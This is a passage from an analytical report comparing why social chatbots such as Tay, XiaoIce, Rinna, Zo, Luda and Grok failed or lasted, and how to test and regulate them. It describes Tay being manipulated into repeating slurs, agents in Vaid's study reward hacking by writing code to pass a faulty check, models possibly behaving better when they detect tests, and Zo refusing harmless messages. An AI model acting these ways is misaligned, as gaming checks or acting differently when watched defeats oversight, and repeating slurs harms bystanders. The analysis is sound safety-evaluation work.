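Vergnolle traces much of the trouble to weak preparation. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, although Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. European law required X to assess the risks of its service, but the three annual reports it had produced did not mention Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. In early December 2026 the European Commission was still investigating.

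## Comparing the explanations: moderation, audience, culture and design

Luda and Grok bring the number of bots to six. Where the table lists nothing as "known", no public evidence has emerged, but that doesn't establish that nothing happened.

| Bot | Who saw its replies | Platform moderation | Route for users' words | The bot's own filtering | Persona | Hostile users | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
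| XiaoIce | The user or group; anyone on Weibo | Strict, with political censorship | Filtered conversations went into its store | Checks on the store; evasion of politics | Affectionate teenage girl | Ordinary users; no organised attack known | Hugely popular; Tencent removed it three times |
| Rinna | Mostly the user; anyone on Twitter | No action known | None, if its language came only from public websites | Not public | Cheeky schoolgirl | Many ordinary users, mostly in private | Millions of users; outlived Microsoft's ownership |
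| Tay | Anyone, on Twitter | No action by Twitter known | Repetition on command; perhaps stored conversations | Prepared answers on a few subjects | Flippant 19-year-old woman | Users of 4chan and 8chan, and others | Offline within 16 hours |
| Zo | Mostly the user | No action known | Learned from conversations, with staff involved | Broad blocklist | Joking young woman | No organised attack, according to Microsoft | Closed after less than three years |
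| Luda | The user, who could post screenshots | No action known | None known; it reused messages from other apps | List of banned words | Friendly female student | Ordinary users, some of whom posted their chats | Withdrawn after 20 days |
| Grok, July 2025 | Anyone on X | Loose, on a platform with the same owner | It followed the tone of the thread | Instructions that encouraged offence | Irreverent wit | Neo-Nazi accounts and others | Replies disabled after about 16 hours, later restored |

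No single factor separates the bots that lasted from those that didn't. Tay and Grok got into trouble in public, but XiaoIce and Rinna also replied in public and lasted, while Luda failed in private chat. Five of the six presented as young women, whether they lasted or not. Tay, Rinna and Luda all had many hostile users, with three different results.

### Moderation

Peter Bright's explanation in Ars Technica appeared within days of Tay's collapse, and Santa Clara University's *Tay and Xiaoice have much to tell us* reproduces the main passage. He wrote that censorship in China, and the restraint it produces in users, "may well protect the bot". He presented this as an intuition and expected researchers to look into it. His argument has three steps:

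1. Chinese platforms delete forbidden posts and can close the accounts of people who write them.
2. People therefore write fewer offensive things, and fewer of those stay online.
3. A bot that learns from these people and their posts has less offensive language to learn.

Several other writers also suggested that differences in censorship played a role. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, contrasted XiaoIce's heavily censored sources with the "free-for-all" of Twitter. The news site Inverse thought it more likely that the Great Firewall had protected XiaoIce from aggression than that Chinese people were nicer than Americans. According to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, observers speculated that Tay failed because of America's free speech protections.

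Some of these versions are weaker than Bright's. The Great Firewall stops people in China from reaching foreign websites, but it doesn't affect messages sent within China to a bot on WeChat. It was also hardly needed to keep 4chan's users away, since few of them could have baited a bot in Chinese. America's free speech protections restrict the government, not Twitter, which was free to delete Tay's tweets or suspend the bot's attackers.

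Bright's own version explains how censorship could keep political posts from XiaoIce, but not how it would keep out offensive ones. His example was the Tiananmen Square massacre, which nobody could have taught XiaoIce about because censors would have deleted the messages. But Tay's worst tweets were racist and sexual, and a system for catching criticism of the Communist Party would not necessarily catch slurs or lewd jokes. Vanian partly acknowledged this when he described XiaoIce's source material as inoffensive "at least to China's authorities". XiaoIce had picked up explicit talk from the Chinese web, and the South China Morning Post linked its removal from WeChat in 2014 to privacy and foul language, not politics.

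Moderation may also have helped XiaoIce indirectly. In *Microsoft's WeChat-based AI bot Xiaobing isn't racist like Tay*, McEleny (2016) suggested that XiaoIce behaved better partly because WeChat had already punished it for misbehaving. She wrote that Microsoft had worked closely with WeChat to make the bot safer before it returned. If so, WeChat helped more by threatening Microsoft than by deleting users' messages. XiaoIce's spam and flirting also embarrassed Microsoft in China early on, which left the company almost two years to improve the bot before anyone compared it with Tay. This is the strongest argument for the moderation explanation, but McEleny offered it only as a possibility and did not explain what Microsoft had changed.

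She also described the closest thing to an experiment comparing the two bots. Charlie Custer, an editor at the news site Tech in Asia, sent XiaoIce some of the remarks that people had sent to Tay. Some of the answers made him doubt the bot's sophistication, but it held up better than Tay and came close to calling him a bad person. The two bots responded differently to similar provocation, so users' politeness can't fully explain the difference. XiaoIce also answered him, so WeChat's censors had evidently let at least some of the remarks through. But Custer was alone in a private chat, with no crowd to help him find a trick that worked. He also ran the test within two weeks of Tay's launch, when Microsoft had good reason to have just checked XiaoIce's filters.

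Rinna is the hardest case to explain with Bright's argument, because it lasted even though Japan has no comparable political censorship and neither LINE nor Twitter is known to have protected it. Censorship in China may have protected XiaoIce, but it also created a risk that Tay never faced. This Week in Asia covered XiaoIce's removal from QQ in 2017, which followed a remark about going to America that would have been harmless almost anywhere else.

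### Audience

Tay's users were not a typical sample of Americans, or even of Twitter users. The British magazine Prospect called Tay a "troll magnet" because it responded only to people who chose to talk to it, and compared the temptation to make it say offensive things to that of teaching someone else's parrot to swear.

The audience explanation starts from this selection. What a bot writes depends partly on what people write to it. Tay attracted more people who wanted it to post vile things than XiaoIce or Rinna did, so it posted more vile things. The group need not have been large. If one in 500 of Tay's 50,000 followers had set out to corrupt it, and each had sent 100 messages, those 100 people could have drawn 10,000 replies, more than a tenth of everything Tay posted.

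The best evidence, posts on 4chan and 8chan, shows that some of Tay's attackers were organised. They made the bot post slurs to abuse other people, whereas ordinary rude users abuse the bot itself, for example by telling Rinna to die. Ordinary abuse is common in America too. Neff and Nagy cite research from 2015 in which people regularly used swear words and sexual words with chatbots. Robert Hoffer, who co-created SmarterChild, a chatbot popular on American messaging services in the early 2000s, told The Daily Dot that users tried to talk it into having sex with them. They also tried to "Captain Kirk it", after the *Star Trek* captain who argues computers into destroying themselves. Microsoft bought the company behind SmarterChild in 2007, so it had access to this experience nine years before Tay.

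Fame may have drawn the organised attackers to Tay, but fame alone doesn't ruin a bot, since XiaoIce had 40 million followers on Weibo. Microsoft's invitation to teach Tay looks more dangerous, because people learned from it that their words would change a large company's product. The contrast with XiaoIce is only partial, because according to Neff and Nagy the head of its development team boasted that it had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop". But he was describing its technology to readers of a magazine, while Tay's invitation was part of how Microsoft introduced the bot to its users.

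Tay's failure also added to its fame. People saw the screenshots and came to try for themselves, much as Japanese users began asking Rinna about Hitler after hearing about Tay. Suppose each offensive public reply draws an average of r more people who each get the bot to produce another. If r is 0.5, one offensive reply leads to a total of two, counting the first (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2). If r is 0.9, the total is ten. If r is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until people lose interest or the developer steps in. Nobody has measured r for any of these bots, but it should be high on a public feed where anyone can copy a successful trick, and near zero in a private chat unless users post screenshots, as Luda's did.

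Mitsuku is the hardest case for this explanation. According to its maker's account in Mind Matters, it survived several organised attempts by 4chan users to corrupt it. A hostile audience was not enough, because a person had to approve what the bot had learned before it could reuse it.

### Culture

Two days after Tay's launch, Victor Mair, an American scholar of the Chinese language, asked on Language Log why English-speaking users had been so quick to make their bot vulgar, and why Chinese and Japanese users "never thought much of messing around with it". Chinese and Japanese users had in fact messed around with their bots, but other people were already answering the question as if they hadn't. BBC's *Tay* concluded that western audiences react very differently to a chatbot they can influence, but it based this broad claim on only one bot from each side.

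SoraNews24's *As Microsoft US's AI chatbot turns racist troll, Japan's won't shut up* (2016) attributed the contrast to "our respective Internet cultures". This explanation is more plausible than one based on national manners, since a message board can have customs that most people in its country don't share. But 4chan began as an English-language imitation of a Japanese image board, so anonymous mischief was familiar on the Japanese internet too.

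Lili Cheng's account deserves more weight because she directed the laboratory where Microsoft developed Tay. An article excerpted by Microsoft reports that Tay had described a selfie of hers as the "cougar in the room". In an interview quoted in Women of IxD's *Lili Cheng*, she said the lesson was that developers should think more about the people who use bots, not that bots are bad. She said much of this was about human conversation and "social norms". In 2016, she also gave a keynote in New York on lessons from XiaoIce, which O'Reilly lists as *Humanizing AI development*.

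Cheng attributes the bots' different results to norms, but she doesn't blame Americans for having the wrong ones. On her account, Microsoft bears much of the responsibility, since a developer can study a country's norms before launching a bot there. Her explanation is hard to test because it doesn't identify which norm differed between China and America, or how that norm changed what Tay posted.

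A version that researchers can test has these premises:

1. People in China and Japan like the idea of a chatbot companion more than Americans do.
2. People who like the idea of a chatbot companion are less likely to abuse one.
3. A bot whose users rarely abuse it is less likely to produce abuse.

Reasonable evidence now supports the first premise, at least in China. Psychologists in Canada asked 675 university students, 419 of East Asian descent and 256 of European descent, how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot, a friend or a stranger. Both groups preferred a stranger to a chatbot, but the gap was 0.23 standard deviations among the students of East Asian descent and 0.99 among those of European descent. The students then read a friendly exchange of messages and learned either that one of the writers was a chatbot or that both were people. Both groups approved less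 of the exchange with a chatbot, but the drop was smaller among the students of East Asian descent (0.88 standard deviations, compared with 1.26).

The same psychologists then surveyed 360 adults in the United States, 314 in China and 310 in Japan. The Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than talking to a stranger, while the Americans expected the opposite. When they read about someone else's bond with a chatbot, the Americans approved of it 0.60 standard deviations less than of a bond with a person. Among the Chinese participants, the difference was 0.18, which was not statistically significant. The Japanese participants did not differ significantly from the Americans on this measure. Participants in both Asian countries were more inclined than the Americans to attribute human qualities to technology, which partly explained how much they expected to enjoy talking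 to a chatbot.

None of the participants talked to a chatbot, and the main measures did not cover insulting or tricking one. The researchers used ChatGPT to write the second study's sample conversation, so that study took place at least eight years after XiaoIce's launch. By then, XiaoIce's popularity may have been a cause as well as a result of Chinese people's more favourable attitudes to chatbots.

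Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents*, studied what people wrote unprompted. They collected 753,807 American tweets and 199,089 Weibo posts about chatbots and voice assistants, dating from July 2017 to January 2023. Software grouped posts that used similar language, and the researchers then read samples and labelled the groups. Some of the results were:

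| Subject of the posts | Twitter, United States | Weibo, China |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the program a task, such as setting an alarm | 44.2% | 10.9% |
| Chatting with it socially | 3.7% | 16.8% |
| Experiences and opinions of it | 17.3% | 34.3% |
| Political issues | 2.2% | 0% |

These percentages cover only the posts that the software could assign to a subject, which were fewer than half of the total. The products also differed. Liu and colleagues list Siri, Alexa, Cortana, Google Assistant and ChatGPT among the American products, with Replika as the only companion. Alexa owners will write about alarms whatever their culture. Censorship, or users' fear of it, is a more likely cause of the zero for political posts on Weibo than a complete lack of interest, so the moderation that Bright described probably affected these data on culture too.

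Liu and colleagues also measured how warmly people wrote about each kind of program. They trained a model that represents words as lists of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. They then compared the names of the products with words for warmth and coldness:

warmth score = (average similarity to warm words − average similarity to cold words) ÷ standard deviation of the similarities

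If the averages were 0.40 and 0.30 and the standard deviation 0.20, the score, which can range from −2 to 2, would be 0.5. Chinese users associated more warmth and competence with voice assistants and with devices that have a physical body. We can learn little about XiaoIce from this, because Liu and colleagues classed it as a text-based program without a body.

Even if the first premise is true, the second doesn't follow from it, because people who like chatbots may still abuse them. "Flirt" and "tease" were among the typical words in the posts about social chat, and some of Luda's users sexually harassed a bot they had sought out for company. Attributing human qualities to a bot might make people kinder to it, but it might also make bullying it more fun. Neither the surveys nor the social media study tested which effect is stronger.

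Rinna is also hard to explain this way, because it was popular even though its users were often abusive. Culture may well help explain why so many people in China wanted a companion like XiaoIce, but the evidence on culture mostly concerns popularity rather than whether a bot avoided scandal.

### Design

The design explanation concerns what users could make a bot repeat, what it carried from one conversation into another, and who saw the result. Its main premise is that users' hostile words harm other people only if the bot passes them on. If two bots face equally hostile users, the one that passes those words on more easily should do worse.

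Privacy and filtering can each prevent most of the harm from a chatbot's vile replies, even if users remain just as hostile. Suppose a bot receives 1,000 hostile messages and gives vile replies to 50 of them. In private chats, at most 50 people see those replies, and all of them were trying to provoke the bot. On a public feed where each reply reaches 1,000 strangers, the same replies would be shown 50,000 times. A filter that catches nine in ten of them would cut that to 5,000.

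An older, simpler bot provides some of the best evidence. Fortune (2016) reported that Coca-Cola had launched a bot in 2015 to retweet fans' messages, and that the publisher Gawker Media had got it to post excerpts from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Gawker did this without a crowd from 4chan. A retweeting bot can be exploited in this way because it posts strangers' words on a company's public account, as Tay did when told to "repeat after me", even if it can't hold a conversation or learn from users.

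Microsoft's other bots also fit this explanation. Spencer reported that XiaoIce's framework ran bots in China, Japan, Indonesia, India and the United States. None of them collapsed as Tay did, despite their very different users. However, most of them launched after Tay, when Microsoft had learned to be careful, and bots on the same framework may have had different filters.

Observers disagreed about whether Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) stated that Microsoft had designed the system to use text from its conversations in its replies. A commenter in *What can we learn from Microsoft's Tay*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, endorsed the opposite view, that Tay learned nothing on Twitter and was repeating old training data. Both accounts fit the design explanation, but Microsoft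 would have needed to screen what users typed under the first and clean its own data under the second.

Neff and Nagy describe both XiaoIce and Tay as searching recorded conversations for a suitable answer. XiaoIce's team claimed that its known scenarios covered 51% of common human conversations, which would leave nearly half uncovered. When a bot has no good match, it can guess, change the subject or send an editorial response. Developers choose which it does, and their choice matters most for the strange questions that attackers tend to ask, such as whether the Holocaust happened.

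New America goes further and treats Microsoft's decision to release Tay on Twitter as a design choice. That is fair when assigning responsibility, but if design includes the platform, the publicity and therefore the audience, no outcome could count as evidence against the design explanation.

Rinna is again the hardest case to explain if "design" is meant in the narrower sense. It also failed publicly on questions about Hitler in the same week, yet no comparable scandal followed. A weak design does limited damage if few people exploit the weakness and few others notice. The design explanation also relies heavily on guesswork, because outsiders have never been able to inspect the programs.

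### Why no factor can have a percentage

These cases can't show what percentage of the difference between the bots each cause explains, partly because the causes depend on each other. Tay's copied slurs required both a function that repeated users' words and people who wanted to misuse it. If either had been missing, almost none of those tweets would have appeared. Each cause therefore accounts for nearly 100% of the copied slurs, and the shares add up to nearly 200%.

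The factors also changed together. XiaoIce, for example, differed from Tay in moderation, audience, culture and design. Even if each factor had only two possible values, there would be 16 combinations, and six bots can cover at most six of them.

Failures in private chats mostly went unseen, and nobody outside Microsoft can count the users who received remarks like Zo's on the Quran and ignored them. Public failures are also hard to verify, because Microsoft deleted many of Tay's tweets, and Sophie Kleeman of Gizmodo, quoted in Mind Matters, warned that some of the surviving screenshots might be fakes.

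Most evidence of success comes from the companies themselves. Microsoft reported XiaoIce's long conversations and the absence of coordinated attacks on Zo, and Mitsuku's maker reported that the bot had repelled attacks from 4chan. These claims may all be true, but companies have more reason to publicize attacks they repel than attacks that succeed. People also tend to compare famous successes with famous disasters. Ruuh in India and the Indonesian version of Rinna were neither, so these comparisons rarely include them, although they would help show what usually happens when a company runs such a bot.

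### The closest pairs

Rinna's Twitter account and Tay come closest to a controlled comparison between countries. Both were replying on Twitter in the same week, so the platform's rules and the visibility of replies cannot easily explain why only Tay became a worldwide scandal.

Rinna and Tay differed in more than culture. Rinna had been public for almost eight months, which gave its developers time to find and fix problems, while Tay was in its first day. Rinna may not have had a function like "repeat after me", and there is no sign that an organised group attacked it. It replied in Japanese, which far fewer journalists around the world could read.

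The number of replies also matters, because the same fault would have looked worse in the United States if Tay posted far more than Rinna did in Japan. MIT Technology Review put Tay's output at more than 96,000 tweets, but there is no comparable count for Rinna. If one reply in 1,000 were vile for both bots, Tay would have posted about 96 vile tweets in 16 hours, while Rinna, at a hypothetical 500 replies a day on Twitter, would have posted one every two days.

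Comparing Tay with Zo is a better test of whether American users caused Tay's failure, because both chatbots served young Americans and had similar personas. Zo lasted more than two years, so American users did not inevitably ruin a Microsoft chatbot.

But comparing Tay with Zo can't show which change protected Zo, because the private chats, the blocklist, the gradual release and the monitoring by staff should each have reduced the risk. The organised attackers also seem to have stayed away. To test whether the blocklist would have been enough, Microsoft would have had to let Zo answer strangers in public on Twitter, as Tay had, and wait until 4chan users targeted it.

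## What testing a chatbot on its own can and cannot show

Microsoft ran user studies and stress tests on Tay before releasing it, but did not foresee what happened on its first day on Twitter. The tests may have been poor, but even a good test of a chatbot on its own leaves out the people who will write to it, the strangers who will read its replies and the staff who can switch it off.

This section examines the claim that a social chatbot's safety depends on the combination of the bot and its deployment environment. On this view, a bot that is safe enough in one environment can be unsafe in another, and a different bot can fail disastrously in an environment that the first handles well. A test result therefore describes a bot under the conditions of the test, and the developer needs a separate reason to expect the same result elsewhere. The bot's own quality still matters under this claim.

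### Two sources of the claim

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about AI safety by looking at a model alone. One example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be ordinary, such as a reminder about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives. To stop the model from writing phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners.

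A chatbot's remarks can depend on their setting in a similar way, as XiaoIce's wish to go to America did in China.

However, the essay is mostly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to bias and toxic language. This limits how far the argument applies to Tay. People misused a function to make Tay repeat slurs, but its reply that the Holocaust was made up would have offended almost anyone who received it.

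Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from safety engineering. Engineers once examined each part of a system separately and treated the sum of the results as an assessment of the whole. That approach suited hazardous materials in tightly controlled processes, but it works badly when people and software can interact in many ways. Weidinger and her co-authors, who all worked at Google DeepMind, propose three layers of evaluation:

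- Capability tests examine the system and its parts, including its training data, filters and output.
- Studies of human interaction examine how people use the system and how it affects them.
- Studies of systemic impact examine the effects on a community, an institution or society.

A capability test of Tay would have checked whether it could produce an antisemitic sentence. A study of human interaction would have examined what young Americans do with a bot advertised as having "zero chill". An evaluation at the third layer would have examined, among other things, what happens when thousands of people can see which tricks work and newspapers report the results.

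Weidinger and colleagues call capability tests "critical, but insufficient". They collected the evaluations they knew of up to October 2023, and few covered the other two layers. They also say that some effects on society may be impossible to measure before release, and suggest using forecasts or evidence from comparable technologies instead. For Tay, Microsoft could have used the counts of abuse sent to Rinna as such evidence.

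### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A bot sends a million replies a day and answers 20% of hostile messages offensively. In private chat, 0.1% of the messages it receives are hostile and one person reads each reply. On a public feed under attack, 10% are hostile and 500 people read each reply. The number of times somebody reads an offensive reply is then:

offensive readings = replies × share of messages that are hostile × failure rate × readers per reply

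| | Private chat | Public feed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile messages a day | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Offensive replies a day, at a 20% failure rate | 200 | 20,000 |
| Readers per reply | 1 | 500 |
| Offensive readings a day, at a 20% failure rate | 200 | 10,000,000 |
| Offensive readings a day, at a 0.1% failure rate | 1 | 50,000 |

When the same bot moves from private chat to the public feed, people read its offensive messages 50,000 times as often. A laboratory test that measured only the failure rate would give 20% in both cases.

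The bot's own failure rate matters too, as the last row shows. Cutting it from 20% to 0.1% reduces the number of offensive readings in public from 10 million to 50,000. That is still 250 times as many as the worse bot causes in private chat, but a company that has already decided to run its bot in public would be foolish to ignore a 200-fold reduction.

Two bots with the same measured failure rate can also fail in different ways. Suppose testers send 1,000 different hostile messages and get one offensive reply, a rate of 0.1%. The bot may fail at random about once in every thousand attempts, or one trick may work every time, as "repeat after me" did with Tay. The difference matters on a public feed because people copy whatever works. If half of the hostile messages came to use a trick that never failed, the bot would fail at least 50% of the time and cause 25 million offensive readings a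 day, more than the supposedly worse bot. Testers can easily distinguish the two cases by sending the successful message again a few dozen times.

### When the surroundings change the bot's behaviour

So far the example has assumed that the setting affects how many hostile messages arrive and how many people read the replies, but not how the bot answers a given message. If xAI's explanation is right, Grok is a counterexample, because it matched the tone of the thread. Suppose a bot answers 0.1% of hostile messages offensively in an empty test conversation, but 5% in a thread already full of abuse. People would then read its offensive replies 2.5 million times a day in public, when the developer would have expected 50,000 from the test.

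Some of the clearest recent evidence of this kind comes from programming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding problems to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. One of the automatic checks on the agents' code was faulty, so correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty check.

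When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and let them read a record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Every agent used the same model and had the rule against cheating in its instructions.

A single sentence in the instructions also had a large effect. When agents read that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated even though the record was empty, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Similarly, xAI reported that restoring a few lines of instructions was enough to change what Grok wrote.

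The setting didn't affect every model equally. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. The same record led most agents of another model to cheat, which is good evidence for considering a model and its setting together.

Marking the cheat as rejected helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A social platform that labels a hateful post but leaves it in the thread may have a similar problem, since a bot reading the thread still receives the post. This is only an analogy, and nobody has tested it on Grok.

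Vaid also found that 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%. Most of the effect therefore seems to have come from the conversation itself, and a tester who starts every trial with an empty conversation would miss that part.

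These experiments tested cheating on code, not insulting strangers, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Even after cheating had spread through networks of 256 agents on one problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next. The experiments are strong evidence that how a model behaves alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves with others, but they don't show how much worse a companion chatbot would become on a hostile feed.

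A language model may behave better in a test than with the public if it can detect signs that it is being tested. Those signs may not be hard to detect, since test messages are often tidy, hostile from the first line and unconnected to any earlier chat. A developer could check for this by placing the same hostile request in an obvious test and, with the user's permission, in a copy of a real conversation. If the bot failed much more often in the copied conversation, the ordinary test would be understating its failure rate, though the longer history might account for some of the gap. This problem hardly arises with a simple retrieval system.

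### What a laboratory test can find

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to put a safety measure in the model and sometimes in the system around it or the place where people use it. He considers blanket statements excluding either approach unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor write that testing and training models for safety is not useless, and they accept that some material, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Grok's production of such images was therefore a defect in any setting.

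A laboratory test without a crowd or a Twitter account could have shown that Tay would repeat anything on command and comment on photographs of Hitler.

Laboratory tests are also better than public use for finding a cause. xAI could not responsibly have experimented with Grok's instructions on the live service, because every failed attempt would have exposed the public to more antisemitic posts.

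Testing chatbots on their own also allows fair comparisons between systems. If one bot talks to lonely teenagers and another to office workers, the number of complaints each receives won't show which is better made. Sending both the same messages removes that difference. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) did this with conversations that reflected different stages of a personal crisis. Companion apps and Grok 4.3 had high rates of harm, Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the middle, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had substantially lower rates.

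However, a ranking may not hold in a different setting. In Vaid's experiments, the Anthropic model resisted a teammate's cheat and the OpenAI models did not. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues that found nearly the reverse, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5. The two studies used different versions of the models, so they don't contradict each other, but they are a reason to compare models in more than one setting before choosing one.

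### Testing companions in longer conversations

Several studies from 2026 try to make tests of companion chatbots more realistic. The crisis study examined finished products as well as general models, because a companion app's developer adds instructions, a character and other features that a test of the underlying model alone would leave out.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes a way to test the companion app Replika without exposing vulnerable people to it. The researchers created artificial users representing different at-risk groups and had them talk to Replika in high-risk scenarios. To keep the artificial users in character, a separate program scored how well each message fitted the user's character and situation before it was sent. The researchers collected 1,674 dialogues and labelled them for emotion, type of response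 and harm.

*CompanionSafe* (2026), from Xi'an Jiaotong University, covers more combinations of user and companion. It has 1,300 settings, each with a user, a matching companion character and a situation, divided into four conversation lengths. Risk increased as conversations grew longer, for both commercial and openly available models. Existing programs for detecting harmful messages also missed harms specific to companionship.

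That result matters for bots like XiaoIce, whose sessions averaged 23 exchanges. A test that scores one reply to one message covers only the start of such a session. It can detect a slur, but not a bot that gradually encourages a user to rely on it, or that agrees a little more each time the user says life is hopeless.

Artificial users make these tests safe and repeatable, but their realism is uncertain. A program that plays a lonely teenager may write what its developers expect a lonely teenager to write. Rinna's users typed "die" again and again, which a designer might have left out as too dull. Real people also come back after weeks, remember what the bot told them, and may show its replies to their friends. These tests concern harm within a relationship between one user and one bot, so they would be the wrong tests for a bot that posts to strangers.

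### What a test plan should specify

A useful test plan starts with the setting where the chatbot will be used. The table gives invented entries for a bot like Tay, which replies in public on a large social network.

| What to specify | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Audience | Americans aged 18 to 24, plus anyone else who notices the bot; 0.1% of messages hostile on a normal day and 10% under attack |
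| Visibility | Everyone can read every reply; 500 readers on average, and far more if a screenshot spreads |
| Attackers | 50 paid outsiders, who work for three days and share every trick that succeeds |
| What the bot takes in and learns | The user's message, photographs, profile and earlier posts; nothing from one user reaches another without approval |
| Who can stop it | An employee on duty at all hours, who can halt all posts within five minutes |
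| When to test again | After any change to the instructions, data, model or platform, or a sudden rise in hostile messages |

Testers playing attackers should share their successes because real attackers do. Fifty testers working separately may each find a different weak trick, but if they share a message board, they can improve on the best one. Vaid similarly recommends that tests of AI agents let the agents see one another's graded work. Outside testers are also useful because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a developer has little incentive to search hard for misuse it can't prevent. If it found any, it would have to release the product knowing about the danger.

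Testers should also send harmless messages that resemble hostile ones. Zo would have done well in a test made up only of trolling about religion, because it refused almost everything. Messages about a bar mitzvah, or about being bullied for being Muslim, would have shown that it refused harmless messages too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect models that lack context both to miss real misuse and to refuse innocent requests.

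The test plan should cover everything the bot takes in, because hostile material can also come from outside the user's message. Such material reached Grok through earlier posts in the thread and, in August 2026, through users' profiles. A tester who only typed messages into a chat window would have missed both routes.

Staff should separately test how quickly they can shut a chatbot down. At Tay's rate of about 100 tweets a minute, a five-minute delay means about 500 more tweets, and a three-hour delay about 18,000. They should rehearse the shutdown, ideally at 3 a.m., because the faulty update to Grok went out at about 11 p.m. and employees noticed the bad replies only the next day.

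A developer should also decide in advance what result would stop the release. Suppose it will accept offensive replies being read at most 1,000 times a day on the public feed in the worked example. With 100,000 hostile messages a day and 500 readers per reply, the bot can fail on at most two messages a day, or one in 50,000. A few hundred successful tests can't show that the failure rate is that low. If a bot passes n independent tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 50,000 would therefore take about 150,000 tests without a failure, and the test messages would have to resemble the ones that attackers send.

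The developer could instead change how the bot is deployed. Limiting each reply to five readers would reduce how often people read offensive replies as much as making the bot produce them 100 times less often, and it might be much easier. Slowing the bot down or having staff approve its posts during an attack would also help.

The plan needs to limit the harm to any one user as well as the total number of offensive readings. In the example's private chat, a bot that answered every hostile message offensively would cause exactly 1,000 readings a day and pass. Those messages may include a joke in poor taste from a 14-year-old, who shouldn't get a vile reply merely because nobody else will see it.

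Even a plan this detailed can't cover everything. Nobody testing Rinna in 2015 would have known that a scandal about an American bot would prompt Japanese users to ask Rinna about Hitler. A gradual release with close monitoring can reveal some of what the plan missed, though a small early audience may be friendlier than a later one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that misuse is easier to identify afterwards than to prevent message by message, because staff can examine hundreds of messages from an account together.

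### Companion-chatbot rules in California and China

Recent laws place many of their duties on whoever offers a companion chatbot to the public. California's first such law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) gives the text of the law, which applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. The operator must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might be misled. From July 2027, the operator must also report each year how often it referred users to crisis services, which can only be counted once the service is in use.

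A second law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, adds much more specific protections for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), it is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the law.

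Under the law, whose text CalMatters (2026) reproduces, operators that allow children to use their chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified one. The assessment must cover the bot's design, configuration and operation. Operators may rely only on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions given outside the setting where people use the bot, but they must then justify running no other evaluations.

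Other duties concern the service around the bot. By default, a child may chat for at most one hour per session and two hours a day. The daily limit stops users from getting around the session limit by starting again, as they could with XiaoIce's 30-minute limit. Operators must give outsiders a way to report incidents, and by 2028 they must test with children and parents whether people can find and use the safety features. Lecher reports that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law lets an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat connect the child directly to a crisis line instead.

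The law also requires independent audits every two years, but the first is not due until 1 January 2029 or the chatbot's public release, whichever is later. A bot that launches in mid-2027 could therefore run for 18 months with only its operator's own risk assessment, much longer than the 20 days Luda lasted or the 16 hours Tay did.

The rule on retesting is weak against accidental changes. An operator must repeat the risk assessment before an update that "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. But xAI's July 2025 update to Grok restored old instructions by accident, and a company in that position might not realise it had made a material change until the bot was already posting hate speech.

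Adam's Law would also do little about harm to bystanders, such as the effect of a racist public reply on a stranger, because it covers harms caused by a child's own use of a companion chatbot. A rebuff like the one Zo gave about being Muslim might count as discrimination, but a court would probably have to decide.

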